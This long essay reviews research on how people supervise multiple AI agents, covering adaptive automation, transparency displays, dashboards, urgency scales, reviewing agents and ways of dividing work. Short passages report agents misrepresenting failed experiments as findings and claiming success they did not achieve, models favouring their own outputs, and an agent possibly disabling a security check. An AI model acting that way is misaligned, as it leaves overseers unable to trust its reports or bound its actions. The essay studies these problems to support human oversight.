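Automation may improve performance simply because it does some of the work. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2007 experiment by Wilson and Russell, who recorded the brain, heart and eye activity of people controlling four simulated drones. When the signals indicated high workload, the system slowed the targets and made messages about the drones easier to reach. Performance was 50% better with this help than without it. That figure combines the effect of the help with the effect of its timing, and few real systems can slow down the events their operators have to handle.

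A 2003 experiment by Sebok and colleagues, also in the review, separated the effect of getting help from the effect of its timing. Students did a tracking task, continually correcting a drifting marker. One group got help when their brain activity indicated rising workload. A second group got the same help on the first group's schedule, regardless of their own workload, and a third got it at random times. The first group tracked better than the other two and reported less workload, so the timing mattered. But tracking demands constant attention, so a badly timed change may disrupt it more than it would disrupt reading code.

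Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 1997 study in which Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a tool that worked out descent paths for aircraft. Pupil size and heart rate indicated a lower workload when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or came on only in light traffic. Constant help was more demanding, perhaps because using the tool also took some attention.

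Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also report an experiment in which people supervised simulated air and ground vehicles while watching a map for changes. In one condition, software took over identifying targets only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. People in this condition later noticed more changes than those who got the software regardless of their performance.

The kind and amount of help seem to have different effects. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, combined low, intermediate and high levels of automation with schedules that ran the automation 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. They compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control. Participants also had to monitor a display as a second task.

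The level of automation mostly determined how well people did the main task and how well they understood the situation. They did the task best with low automation and understood the situation best with intermediate automation. The share of time under automation mostly determined how heavy the work felt and how well people did the second job, which they did better as that share grew. The benefits did not simply add up, because people using low automation did not perform best on the 60% schedule.

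Because automation followed a preset schedule, this experiment did not test whether a system can recognise when a person is busy. The results do suggest that an engineer who needs time for other work should let the agent run alone for longer. Giving the agent more of the decisions in each run may not provide the same relief.

### Returning work to keep people alert

Most of these systems give the machine more to do. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), the experimenters instead briefly returned a task to the person. Over three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed.

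In the middle of the second session, one group took over watching the engines for 10 minutes. In another group, people took over only if they had been detecting too few failures. The engine task stayed automated throughout for the remaining participants.

Everyone detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both groups that had been given the task back detected significantly more failures, even though the automation was running again. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. Someone who had been catching 30 failures in every 100 would now catch about 50. They would still miss half, so the 10 minutes of practice are useful alongside other checks but can't replace them.

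The fixed schedule also worked without measuring anybody's performance, so the regular manual practice that Bainbridge suggested for preserving skills might also help keep the engineer alert. The experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts after the session, or whether practising one task makes people more alert to failures in another.

### An agent that changes its own autonomy

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested switching with an agent that worked alongside the person. Fifty people each played three eight-minute rounds of a computer game, sorting deliveries in an office with a simulated robot. Shelving a book or completed folder earned 5 points, and putting a piece of rubbish in the bin earned 1. Some steps required both the person and the robot, because only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch their labels.

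Ten people worked with each of the five versions of the robot. With no autonomy, it only followed commands. With low autonomy it also asked what to do, with moderate autonomy it made a suggestion and waited, and with high autonomy it acted and then told the person. The fifth version switched between these levels. For instance, it brought a label without being asked when it was confident about the colour, and otherwise it asked the person.

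| Robot's autonomy | Average score | Average number of commands from the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 30 |
| Low | 197 | 31 |
| Moderate | 203 | 19 |
| High | 211 | 16 |
| Switching | 220 | 17.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, teams performed best with the switching robot, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. The switching robot's lead over the high-autonomy robot was 9 points, less than the value of two books, while scores within each group typically varied by more than 30 points.

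Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with either the switching robot or the high-autonomy robot than with the three less autonomous ones. The benefit therefore probably came from letting the robot answer the doorbell without asking, rather than from switching. People rated the switching robot the most intelligent, although only its lead over the robot with no autonomy was significant.

When an agent keeps consulting a busy partner, most of its messages may go unanswered. The low-autonomy robot sent 2,181 messages in 30 rounds, about nine a minute, and people responded to 27% of them. Some said they missed messages because they were concentrating on their own part of the job. Replying was also awkward because they had to move from the keyboard to the mouse.

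The switching robot did not measure how busy anyone was. It followed rules the researchers had written about the situation, its own confidence and what the person seemed to be doing. The study therefore supports letting an agent act alone on jobs it does reliably, but provides little evidence about changing its autonomy as a person's workload rises. An agent built on a language model would also have to judge its own confidence, which such models often get wrong.

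### Who should decide?

The best argument for automatic switching is that an overloaded person may be too busy to ask for help. O'Hara and Higgins note that operators sometimes leave automation off because setting it up would add to their work. Others may never change the settings. In a 2014 study by Alan and colleagues, which the office-game paper cites, people could choose how much autonomy a system had in switching their electricity tariff. Half chose a semi-autonomous setting, the rest stayed at the lowest level, and nobody chose full autonomy.

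However, automatic changes can surprise people. If an agent starts applying repairs alone while the engineer thinks it is still waiting for approval, nobody is checking those repairs. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that operators often don't know that an automated system has changed mode. A change can also interrupt someone at a bad moment. In a 2011 simulation by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, switching harmed performance when people were already busy, while a high level of automation helped whether they were busy or not. It may therefore be better to leave a reliable agent at the higher level than to switch.

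Manual switching avoids most surprises but takes effort. In 2012, Kidwell and colleagues compared manual and automatic switching with students supervising several simulated vehicles. Students who chose the level of automation themselves performed better and felt more confident than when the system changed it according to their performance, but they also had a higher workload. Kidwell and colleagues suggest that making the choice kept them involved. An engineer with time to spare might accept that tradeoff, but one who is already at the limit can't take on the extra work.

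People tend to prefer choosing how the work is divided. Taylor, Garcia and colleagues showed people photos and videos of driving with low and high workloads, and participants preferred to divide the tasks themselves rather than leave it to the car. But they were not driving, and exercising that control on a busy road is harder than wanting it while looking at a picture.

The two approaches can be combined. In a 2013 experiment by Li and colleagues, students moved a simulated robot arm with help that either they or the system could switch on, and they could override the system's changes. This arrangement generally led to better performance and a lower workload than a fixed level of help or either kind of switching alone. The students still preferred their own commands to the automatic changes, which occasionally confused them.

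Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend letting operators set the conditions for automation before a mission. During the mission, the system could either ask permission to take over a task or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. They would let it act without permission only for specific safety responses. Asking permission adds another request to a busy engineer's queue, so an announcement is more useful under load. But announcing is safe only if the engineer has already limited what the agent may take over, because the engineer may miss the announcement.

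### Delegation by plays

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, propose letting people delegate to machines much as they delegate to other people. The person and the machine share a model that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, so the person can hand over a whole task or only part of it. They borrow the idea of a playbook from team sports and describe a prototype for planning drone missions.

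A play is a short name for a goal and a limited range of ways to reach it. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of a "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players know from the name what to attempt, but they still have many choices. With more time, the captain can specify where particular players should run, or ask to review the plan first.

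The engineer could write a play called "release hour" on a quiet day:

- The login agent may apply repairs that pass the existing tests and that it can undo.
- The test agent keeps working and saves its questions for later.
- The database agent finishes its current batch and then stops.
- Any agent may interrupt if customers can't log in.

When the release approaches, the engineer starts all of this with one command. Most of the thinking is already done, so the engineer keeps control without having to make four decisions at the busiest time. Someone still has to remember to give the command, but a calendar reminder could help.

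Plays also have limits. Miller points out that short instructions depend on a background of shared rules and priorities. A footballer knows not to shoot an opponent even though the playbook doesn't forbid it, but a machine may lack such knowledge. The "release hour" play does not specify whether the login agent may turn off a security check to get a repair to pass. Writing down every such rule would turn the play into a program and lose much of the saving. A large collection of plays would also be hard to remember, just as pilots can lose track of which of many modes an aircraft's computer is in.

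Miller works for the company that developed the Playbook system, and there is still little evidence for plays. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2010 experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which students controlled three drones. The students performed better as they got more levels of automation to choose from, including ready-made scripts for jobs such as targeting. But the experiment compared this with fully manual control, so the improvement may have come from the automation itself rather than from the choice. The students handled unexpected events about equally well in every condition.

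### The cost of taking work back

Giving an agent more autonomy is usually easier than taking it away. To hand over the login fault, the engineer only has to explain the problem and what the agent may change. To take it back, the engineer first has to recover situation awareness by finding out what the agent has tried, what it has changed and what it was about to do.

These drawbacks recur with every change, and *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2013) gives them as a reason not to rely on repeated switching as a long-term strategy. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2007 experiment in which Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi found that switching between manual and automatic play, in either direction, disrupted people playing Tetris. Players did better after a switch to automatic than after a switch to manual when the game was hard, and the reverse when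 it was easy. This fits the idea of adding automation in busy periods and removing it in quiet ones. However, the switches in the experiment followed a schedule, and it is much easier to catch up with a falling block than with a half-finished repair.

In an example with invented figures, the engineer spends 2 minutes handing the login fault to the agent and 12 minutes reading to take it back. While the agent has the job, it saves the engineer 20 minutes an hour. The agent therefore has to keep the job for more than 42 minutes to save more than the 14 minutes spent on the two handovers.

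A shorter handover can still be worthwhile if the engineer can choose when to take the job back. In a busy half-hour, the engineer spends 2 minutes on the handover and saves 10, leaving 8 more minutes for urgent work. The 12 minutes of reading can wait until the afternoon. The shorter handover is worthwhile if a minute in the busy period is worth more than one and a half minutes later.

The exchange fails if the agent gets stuck and returns the job during the rush, because the person then has to do the 12 minutes of reading at the worst time. O'Hara and Higgins describe a General Electric reactor design in which the system for normal operations switches to manual when it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown. That may be sensible for a system designed only for normal operations, but it gives the operators more to do just as their other work increases.

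It is often better for a coding agent to stop, leave the database in a safe state and write down where it got to, so that the engineer can return to the job later. The engineer should be able to stop an agent at any time, which takes only a second. Taking over its work is a separate decision, and it can usually wait until the engineer has time to read what the agent has done, unless customers are affected.

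## Can better displays or supervising agents raise the limit?

In the last example, the engineer had to read for 12 minutes before taking the login fault back from the agent. A display that showed what the agent had tried, and why, might cut that to four minutes. Shorter interactions let one person supervise more agents, as long as they still judge the work as well as before. Designers can shorten interactions by improving displays or by having other agents do some of the supervising.

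### Showing what, why and what next

Transparency is how much of an agent's workings a person can see. Chen and colleagues proposed three levels of transparency in 2018, which Xu and colleagues also use. The levels correspond to perceiving, understanding and anticipating, the three parts of situation awareness. The messages in the last column are invented.

| Level | What the agent shows | What the database agent might show |
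|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its state, its goal and what it has done | 30,000 of 40,000 customers moved; paused |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it is working under | Two tables give different addresses for 212 customers, and it may not delete either |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | If it keeps the newer addresses, it will finish by 3 p.m. with about 10 of them wrong |

In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues tested the step from level 1 to level 2. They used the same two kinds of agent as in their first experiment, with 22 undergraduates. At level 1, the vehicle assistant showed only which vehicles it recommended, and the ship system showed only which readings were abnormal. At level 2, the assistant also showed how it had calculated the scores, and the ship system analysed its readings to help with the diagnosis. This time the researchers recorded accuracy as well.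 These are the averages across same-kind and mixed pairs of agents:

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 42.1 | 36.4 |
| Situation awareness | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Out of the loop | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Correct answers | 75% | 82% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The drop in workload was about two-thirds as large as the rise from watching two agents at once in the first experiment. The gain in accuracy was about one more correct answer in 16 tasks.

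Some of this gain probably came from the display doing part of the task. In the ship task, participants had to count abnormal readings and pick a response from a set of rules, so a display that analysed the readings did some of that work for them. In the vehicle task, they had the scoring formulas at both levels, but at level 2 they could also see the calculations. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of explanation and assistance. The paper also doesn't report the order in which people used the two displays, so practice may account for some of the difference if most started with the plainer one.

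The vehicle assistant's calculations were always reliable, and its recommendations went wrong only when new information arrived. The experiment therefore can't show whether seeing an assistant's reasons helps a person notice when its reasoning is bad. It also didn't test level 3, which would require agents to forecast their own results.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier results conflict. They cite a 2020 review in which Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson concluded that the relation between transparency and performance was still uncertain. They also cite Chen and colleagues' point that it takes effort to absorb the added information.

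Suppose the engineer gets 50 requests a day and spends 30 seconds reading the agent's reasons for each, or 25 minutes in all. If the reasons save 5 minutes of searching through logs on each of 5 requests, the engineer saves no time overall. If the display shows reasons only on demand, and the engineer opens them for those 5 requests and 5 others, reading takes 5 minutes and the engineer saves 20 minutes overall.

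The disagreement may be partly due to how often people had to make decisions. Xu and colleagues' participants had to make one on every task, so the extra information replaced thinking they would have done anyway. Someone supervising agents that mostly work well would read many explanations for work that needs no decision. Showing explanations on demand avoids that, but the supervisor then has to guess from a one-line status which requests need a closer look.

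Xu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of agents first, and making agents more transparent when one person has to supervise several. They argue that showing an agent's reasons is easier than making the agent more intelligent or autonomous. That is probably true for an agent that uses a scoring formula. An agent built on a language model can always produce a reason, but the reason it gives may not be why it acted.

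### A dashboard for coding agents

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied displays for people in the engineer's position. In June 2026 the team interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Most ran two to four at a time, and three was the most common number. That is close to the four or five vehicles one person could supervise in simulations, but it describes what people usually did, and nobody measured how many agents they could supervise.

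The developers mostly started a second or third agent to fill the time they spent waiting for the first. One who ran five or six said they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort, and Long and colleagues grouped their ways of coping into five practices:

- Planning means splitting the work into pieces, choosing one to watch closely, and giving each agent the background and success criteria it needs.
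- Isolating means keeping agents out of each other's files. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.
- Logging means keeping a written record of each task. Developers who switched between windows forgot what they had told each agent to do.
- Observing means arranging the screens so that one glance takes in every agent.
- Triaging means working out which agent needs attention first. The usual signs were a finished task, a question, an error or an unusually long delay.

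Developers most often missed questions and errors, the signs that need a quick response. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, too, the longest waits came from problems the operator hadn't noticed.

The researchers then built a tool to support these practices. It shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, logs each agent's work, and displays a card for every task. The card turns yellow and blinks when the task's agent needs an answer. In August, 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried the tool on small programming projects. Each did one project with the tool and one without, in varying order, and had 20 minutes to finish six tasks.

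| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

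People finished tasks 63% faster with the tool and ran about one more agent at their busiest. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Trust in the agents' output didn't change significantly either. When Long and colleagues asked which arrangement made the output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

The participants worked for the company that built the tool and may have rated it more favorably as a result, but the counts of finished tasks came from logs and recordings. Those counts may understate the benefit, because 14 of the 16 people finished all six available tasks with the tool, and several who used it first applied its planning advice when they later worked without it.

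A more serious limitation is that nobody had to review code or combine the agents' changes. Long and colleagues' tool shortens the time it takes to find the agent that needs help and remember what it was doing, but it helps much less with judging the work. Suppose agents run for 20 minutes at a time, and the engineer's 5-minute interaction consists of 2 minutes of finding and remembering and 3 minutes of judging. A dashboard that halves the first part cuts the interaction to 4 minutes and raises fan-out from 5 to 6. If judging takes 8 minutes, the same dashboard cuts the interaction from 10 minutes to 9 and raises fan-out only from 3 to 3.2.

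However, some participants felt they knew less about their own code when they used the tool. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another said, "I feel like I'm getting dumber". Two said that checking each session themselves had helped them remember what every agent was doing. Another noticed a tendency to keep moving forward without inspecting the work or asking follow-up questions. Long and colleagues did not test how well people understood the code, so these are impressions after 20 minutes of use, but they fit Bainbridge's account of plant operators, who learned about a process by running it.

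Some of the effort that a dashboard removes is therefore useful to someone who may later have to take over. Long and colleagues suggest choosing the amount of detail for each task and giving the developer a quick way to get from the summary back to the code. The engineer might see one line about the renaming agent but every decision the database agent makes.

### A shared scale of urgency

A yellow card shows the engineer that an agent has a question, but not how much harm a delay would do. The Anthropic engineer made this complaint in the remark about the juice box and the bleeding finger. Hochstein connects the remark to a 2004 paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues, which lists ten challenges for making automation a "team player".

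Two of the ten concern interruptions: an agent needs a model of what the people it works with believe and are doing, and it has to work out their current state and intentions by observing them. Hochstein argues that the agents at Anthropic lack a good model of the engineer's goals and state, so they can't tell when to interrupt.

Even an agent that knew the engineer well would need a way to compare its request with those of the others. Urgency is different from importance. A choice between two database designs may matter for years and still wait until Thursday. A useful scale would describe what happens while nobody answers, as in this invented example:

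| What happens while the request waits | How it reaches the engineer |
|---|---|
| The harm grows by the minute, as when customers can't log in | It interrupts at once |
| The agent has stopped, and other agents need its work | It appears when the engineer next finishes something |
| The agent has stopped, but nothing else depends on it | It joins a list |
| The agent has made a choice that it can undo | It appears in a summary at the end of the day |

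The engineer can check afterwards whether an agent picked the right row. Labels such as "high priority" are harder to check because each agent may use them differently.

The savings can be large. Suppose a login failure takes 10 minutes to fix and does 5 minutes' worth of harm for every minute it waits. Ten juice-box requests take a minute each, and each does a tenth of a minute's worth of harm for every minute it waits. If the engineer answers the ten requests first, the login failure waits 10 minutes and does 50 minutes' worth of harm. If the engineer fixes the login failure first, making the ten requests wait does only 10 minutes' worth of harm in total.

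The engineer's situation matters too, as Klein and colleagues' two challenges imply. A question about test data may be welcome while the engineer is waiting for something, but not during the login failure. The scale should therefore determine the order of the requests, with the cutoff for interrupting the engineer depending on what they are doing.

### Agents that sort and summarise

Agents can do some of this supervision, and setting that up is part of the meta-work that Wilmers and colleagues found growing at Anthropic. Hochstein's examples from the study include an agent that sorts requests from other agents and one that reviews another agent's output. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that staff in non-technical jobs have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars and turn messages into to-do lists.

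These helpers take time to build and maintain. If one takes 10 hours to set up and saves 20 minutes a day, it recovers the setup time after 30 working days. If it also needs an hour of maintenance a week, recovering that time takes 15 weeks, and by then a new model may have changed how the other agents behave.

Having an agent sort requests by urgency mainly changes when the engineer reads them. Suppose 100 requests arrive in a day, 5 of them urgent, and each takes 30 seconds to read. The agent forwards 15 immediately and puts the other 85 on a list for the afternoon. The engineer still reads for 50 minutes, but gets 15 interruptions instead of 100. If the agent recognises 90% of urgent requests, it puts an urgent one on the afternoon list about every other day, and the engineer finds it a few hours late. To save reading time, the agent would have to discard some requests or answer them itself,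 and then the engineer might never see an urgent request that the agent failed to recognise.

A coordinating agent that answers other agents' questions could raise the limit much further. If every coding agent asks one 5-minute question an hour, the engineer can supervise 12 agents and has no time for anything else. If the coordinating agent answers four out of five questions, the limit rises to 60. But it has to answer questions that the other agents couldn't, although it may run on the same model. It can do this when it has information they lack, for example by telling the test agent that the renaming agent has changed a function's name. But it can't determine which of two addresses is right any better than the database agent can.

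Summaries save the most reading. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single task. Reading that takes about 13 minutes at 250 words a minute, while a 160-word summary takes less than one. If an engineer also checks one summary in ten against the full text, that adds an average of just over a minute per task, which still leaves a saving of about 11 minutes. These checks show how often the summaries leave out something important, but they catch only about a tenth of the omissions.

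A summary can also repeat a mistake in the work it describes. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second agent that summarised the report accurately would have passed this mistake on to the engineer.

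Agents' reports of success need checking for the same reason. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

### Agents that review other agents' work

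A reviewing agent can save more of the engineer's time than a dashboard because it helps judge the work. Suppose coding agents make 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, and the engineer needs 6 minutes to check each. Checking everything takes 10 hours. A reviewing agent that flags 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the good ones leaves 17 to check, which takes 1 hour 42 minutes, but it misses two faulty changes.

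This assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch one fault as another. But a reviewer that misreads an ambiguous request the same way as the agent it checks will approve the resulting fault every time. The next table compares two cases. In one, every reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each fault. In the other, the reviewers share the misunderstanding behind 5 of the 10 faults.

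| Number of reviewing agents | Faults left, independent errors | Faults left, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

When half the errors are shared, the second and third reviewers add almost nothing. The first now flags only 13 changes, so the engineer finishes in 78 minutes, but some of the time saved comes from the reviewer missing more faults. Fewer flags can mean that the code is better or that the reviewer is missing the same faults as the agents it reviews, and the engineer can't tell which from the workload alone.

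There is also evidence that models favour their own work. In a hiring experiment described in an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), language models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The bias against people's résumés was particularly large, at 68% to 88% across major models. If the engineer corrects an agent's draft, a reviewing agent that runs on the same model might therefore recommend changing it back. The experiment measured preferences rather than the ability to find faults, so it doesn't show how many database faults a reviewing agent would miss. It is still a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as an independent check.

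Even with good reviews, the engineer has plenty to check until the agents' work is nearly always right. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In Epoch's October test, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements, and Hong and colleagues note that a person still had to find and fix each mistake. If an agent meets 13 of a task's 20 requirements, the engineer has to check all 20 to find the 7 failures. If it meets 19, the engineer has much less to fix but just as much to check. Epoch has partly automated one job, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time. A person can also check a chart at a glance.

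The engineer also has to act on what the reviewer finds. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice harmful code that an agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the code, and some said they hadn't paid much attention to the warning. Engineers would presumably ignore more warnings if the reviewer raised many false alarms.

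Reviews are more useful when the reviewer has evidence that the first agent didn't use. A reviewing agent can work from the engineer's original request instead of the coding agent's summary. It can also run on a different model, although two models trained on much the same text may share some mistakes. The most independent check may not need a model at all. If the old database contains 40,000 customers and the new one contains 39,988, a count shows in a second that some are missing. The count can't show whether the addresses are right, so the engineer should spend the reading time on those.

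## How should a mode of cooperation be chosen?

A cooperation mode is a standing arrangement of who proposes, decides, acts and checks. The oldest rule for choosing one is to give each task to whoever does it better. After the database move, for example, a program can count the customers while the engineer judges whether their addresses are right.

### Who does it better?

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with the machines of the time. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven statements, which come to this:

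| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
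| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Several entries in Fitts's list are out of date. Software now searches more text than anyone could read, and coding agents improvise well enough to repair programs they have never seen. Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. They also recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter, so they did not mean engineers to apply the list literally. Many have done so anyway, and a 1997 review found that the list and its variants were still the most common method of dividing work between people and machines.

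Moving a task to a machine creates new work, such as answering the agent's questions, and updating the entries would not solve this larger problem. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that asking "who does what" can't work because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They would rather ask how to make people and machines get along.

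De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of cooperation don't determine whether a particular task should be automated. They defend the list as an explanation of what engineers have already chosen to automate, not as a design method. That defence is fair, but it leaves designers without a method for making the choice.

The list also leaves out how much time people have. A supervisor might judge every kind of refund better than an agent does but have time for only a fifth of the refunds. The supervisor should then take the cases where their judgement makes the most difference and leave the rest to the agent, even though it will judge many of them slightly worse.

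### Designing for dependence

The main alternative, proposed by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues in *Coactive Design*, is to work out how people and agents depend on each other before deciding how autonomous to make an agent. A dependency is hard if one party can't continue without the other, and soft if it involves help that the party could manage without, such as a warning or a progress report.

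People put a lot of effort into soft dependencies, which are easy to overlook. In a pilot study, twelve people played the block-delivery game used in the later experiment, in teams with no agents. About 60% of what the players told each other concerned their progress or where they had seen blocks, none of which they needed to share to finish the game.

In a second paper, *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned the idea into a method. The designer lists the steps of a task and judges whether each party can do each step reliably, with mistakes, only partly or not at all. The designer then judges whether the other party could help, and whether that help is essential, prevents mistakes or only saves time. For any help the designer decides to support, each party must be able to see what it needs to see, predict what the other will do, and direct the other where necessary.

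One example is a robot that can steer around obstacles but can't always determine whether it could drive through one. A person can judge this from a picture, so the robot has to show the person the obstacle, ask before it goes on, and change its route according to the answer.

Here is the same analysis for an invented case, in which a shop's refund agent handles a claim that a lamp arrived broken:

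| Step | Agent | Supervisor's help | What the supervisor must see | What each must be able to predict | What the supervisor must be able to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | Reliable | Not needed | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Judge the damage from a photo | Makes mistakes | Prevents some of them | The photo and the agent's doubts | Supervisor: which claims will arrive. Agent: when to expect an answer | The verdict |
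| Make an exception to the returns policy | Not allowed | Essential | The customer's history | Supervisor: the agent won't pay before it has an answer | The amount |
| Send the payment | Reliable | Can stop an earlier mistake | Payments due to go out | Supervisor: payments go out at 5 p.m. | Cancelling a payment before then |

The table shows why an "approve" button alone would be a poor design for this job. It would let the supervisor stop a payment, but they couldn't judge the damage without the photo or make an exception without a way to set the amount.

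Johnson and colleagues used the method in a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team wrote a script for the robot to grasp and lift the hose without help. But the robot couldn't tell whether it had a proper grip, and the script had removed the operator's chance to check. After many failures, the team let the operator preview each step, and later also change, repeat or skip it. In five competition runs, the operator used 50 scripts and didn't step in during half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

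The team placed first of 26, scoring 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up scored 39. This result doesn't show how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in other ways, such as how well their robots walked. The hose example is better evidence, because the operator's role changed while the team, robot and task stayed the same.

Coactive design is less useful as a guide to workload. The operator had only one robot, yet paused an average of nine times to check the scripts and made an average of seven corrections in each run of up to 30 minutes. Someone who has to step in every two minutes can't supervise many agents. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't directly address how to limit the burden of working jointly. Coactive design can show which kinds of help are possible, but a supervisor with many agents then has to decide which kinds to do without.

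### What should decide the mode?

Supervisors can check an agent less once its error rate on similar cases has been measured and found to be low. If a supervisor checks 30 refunds and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. If they check 300 and find none, it is very probably below 1%. Supervisors should therefore check a new agent more than they are likely to need to later.

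When errors are small and someone can undo them, the agent can act first and a person can check a sample later. When errors could cause large or permanent harm, it is better for a person to approve the action first. Because people miss things, it also helps in these cases to have safeguards that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as a backup or a maximum payment.

The choice depends partly on how much time a supervisor has to intervene. If a payment goes out at 5 p.m., the supervisor can watch the list during the day and cancel what looks wrong. If the money leaves at once, the supervisor can't cancel it afterward and has to approve the payment beforehand. Some decisions, such as blocking a stolen card, can't wait for approval, so people have to set the agent's limits in advance and let it act within them.

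Approval makes most sense when checking is much quicker than doing the job. If a refund takes four minutes by hand and three minutes to check, approving the agent's proposal saves the supervisor only a quarter of the time. The supervisor might do better handling the refund while the agent finds the order and the relevant rule. A result that is quick to check, like a chart or a count, suits either approval or a later check.

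Similar agents are easier to supervise together but are likely to repeat the same mistake, which is a reason to sample every agent's work and to have one switch that stops them all. If the agents are very different, it may be better to give each kind to a different supervisor.

The supervisor's expertise limits what approval can achieve. Someone who approves refunds without knowing the returns policy will delay payments and prevent few errors. They could instead learn the policy by handling simple refunds themselves, while the agent sends difficult questions to a colleague who knows it.

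Finally, the mode has to work in the busiest hour as well as on an average day. A supervisor may manage 80 approvals spread over a day, but not if 50 of them arrive between four and five o'clock. The company should therefore decide before a rush which kinds of case can wait for an answer and which the agent may settle on its own.

### A scheme that includes workload

Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, propose six modes for technical support and discuss the demands that four of them make on people:

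| Mode | Who does what | Demand on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Human-augmented | The person does the job, and the AI offers information and drafts | Not rated |
| Human-in-command | The AI prepares a complete answer, and the person must approve it | Highest for each case |
| Human-in-the-process | The AI does the job except for fixed steps that belong to a person | Not rated |
| Human-in-the-loop | The AI works alone and hands over cases when it is unsure | Very low, with short bursts of intense work |
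| Human-on-the-loop | The AI does the whole job while the person watches and may step in | Moderate but continuous |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI does the whole job unsupervised | None |

The modes run from least to most autonomy, like Feng and colleagues' five user roles, but the demand on the supervisor doesn't fall steadily as autonomy increases. An agent with a human on the loop has more autonomy than one with a human in the loop, yet its supervisor has to pay attention all the time. Two modes can therefore give an agent similar autonomy but require very different work from its supervisor.

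Wulf and colleagues recommend choosing a mode based on the task's complexity, the risk, the system's reliability, and the person's workload, fatigue and vigilance. They would use mandatory approval for high-risk, low-volume work, and handover for large volumes of routine requests with a few difficult exceptions. The advice is sensible, but nobody has tested it. The researchers derived the modes from product pages, technical documents and promotional videos about Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow software, and did not observe any support staff. They call for studies that measure errors, completion times and satisfaction in each mode.

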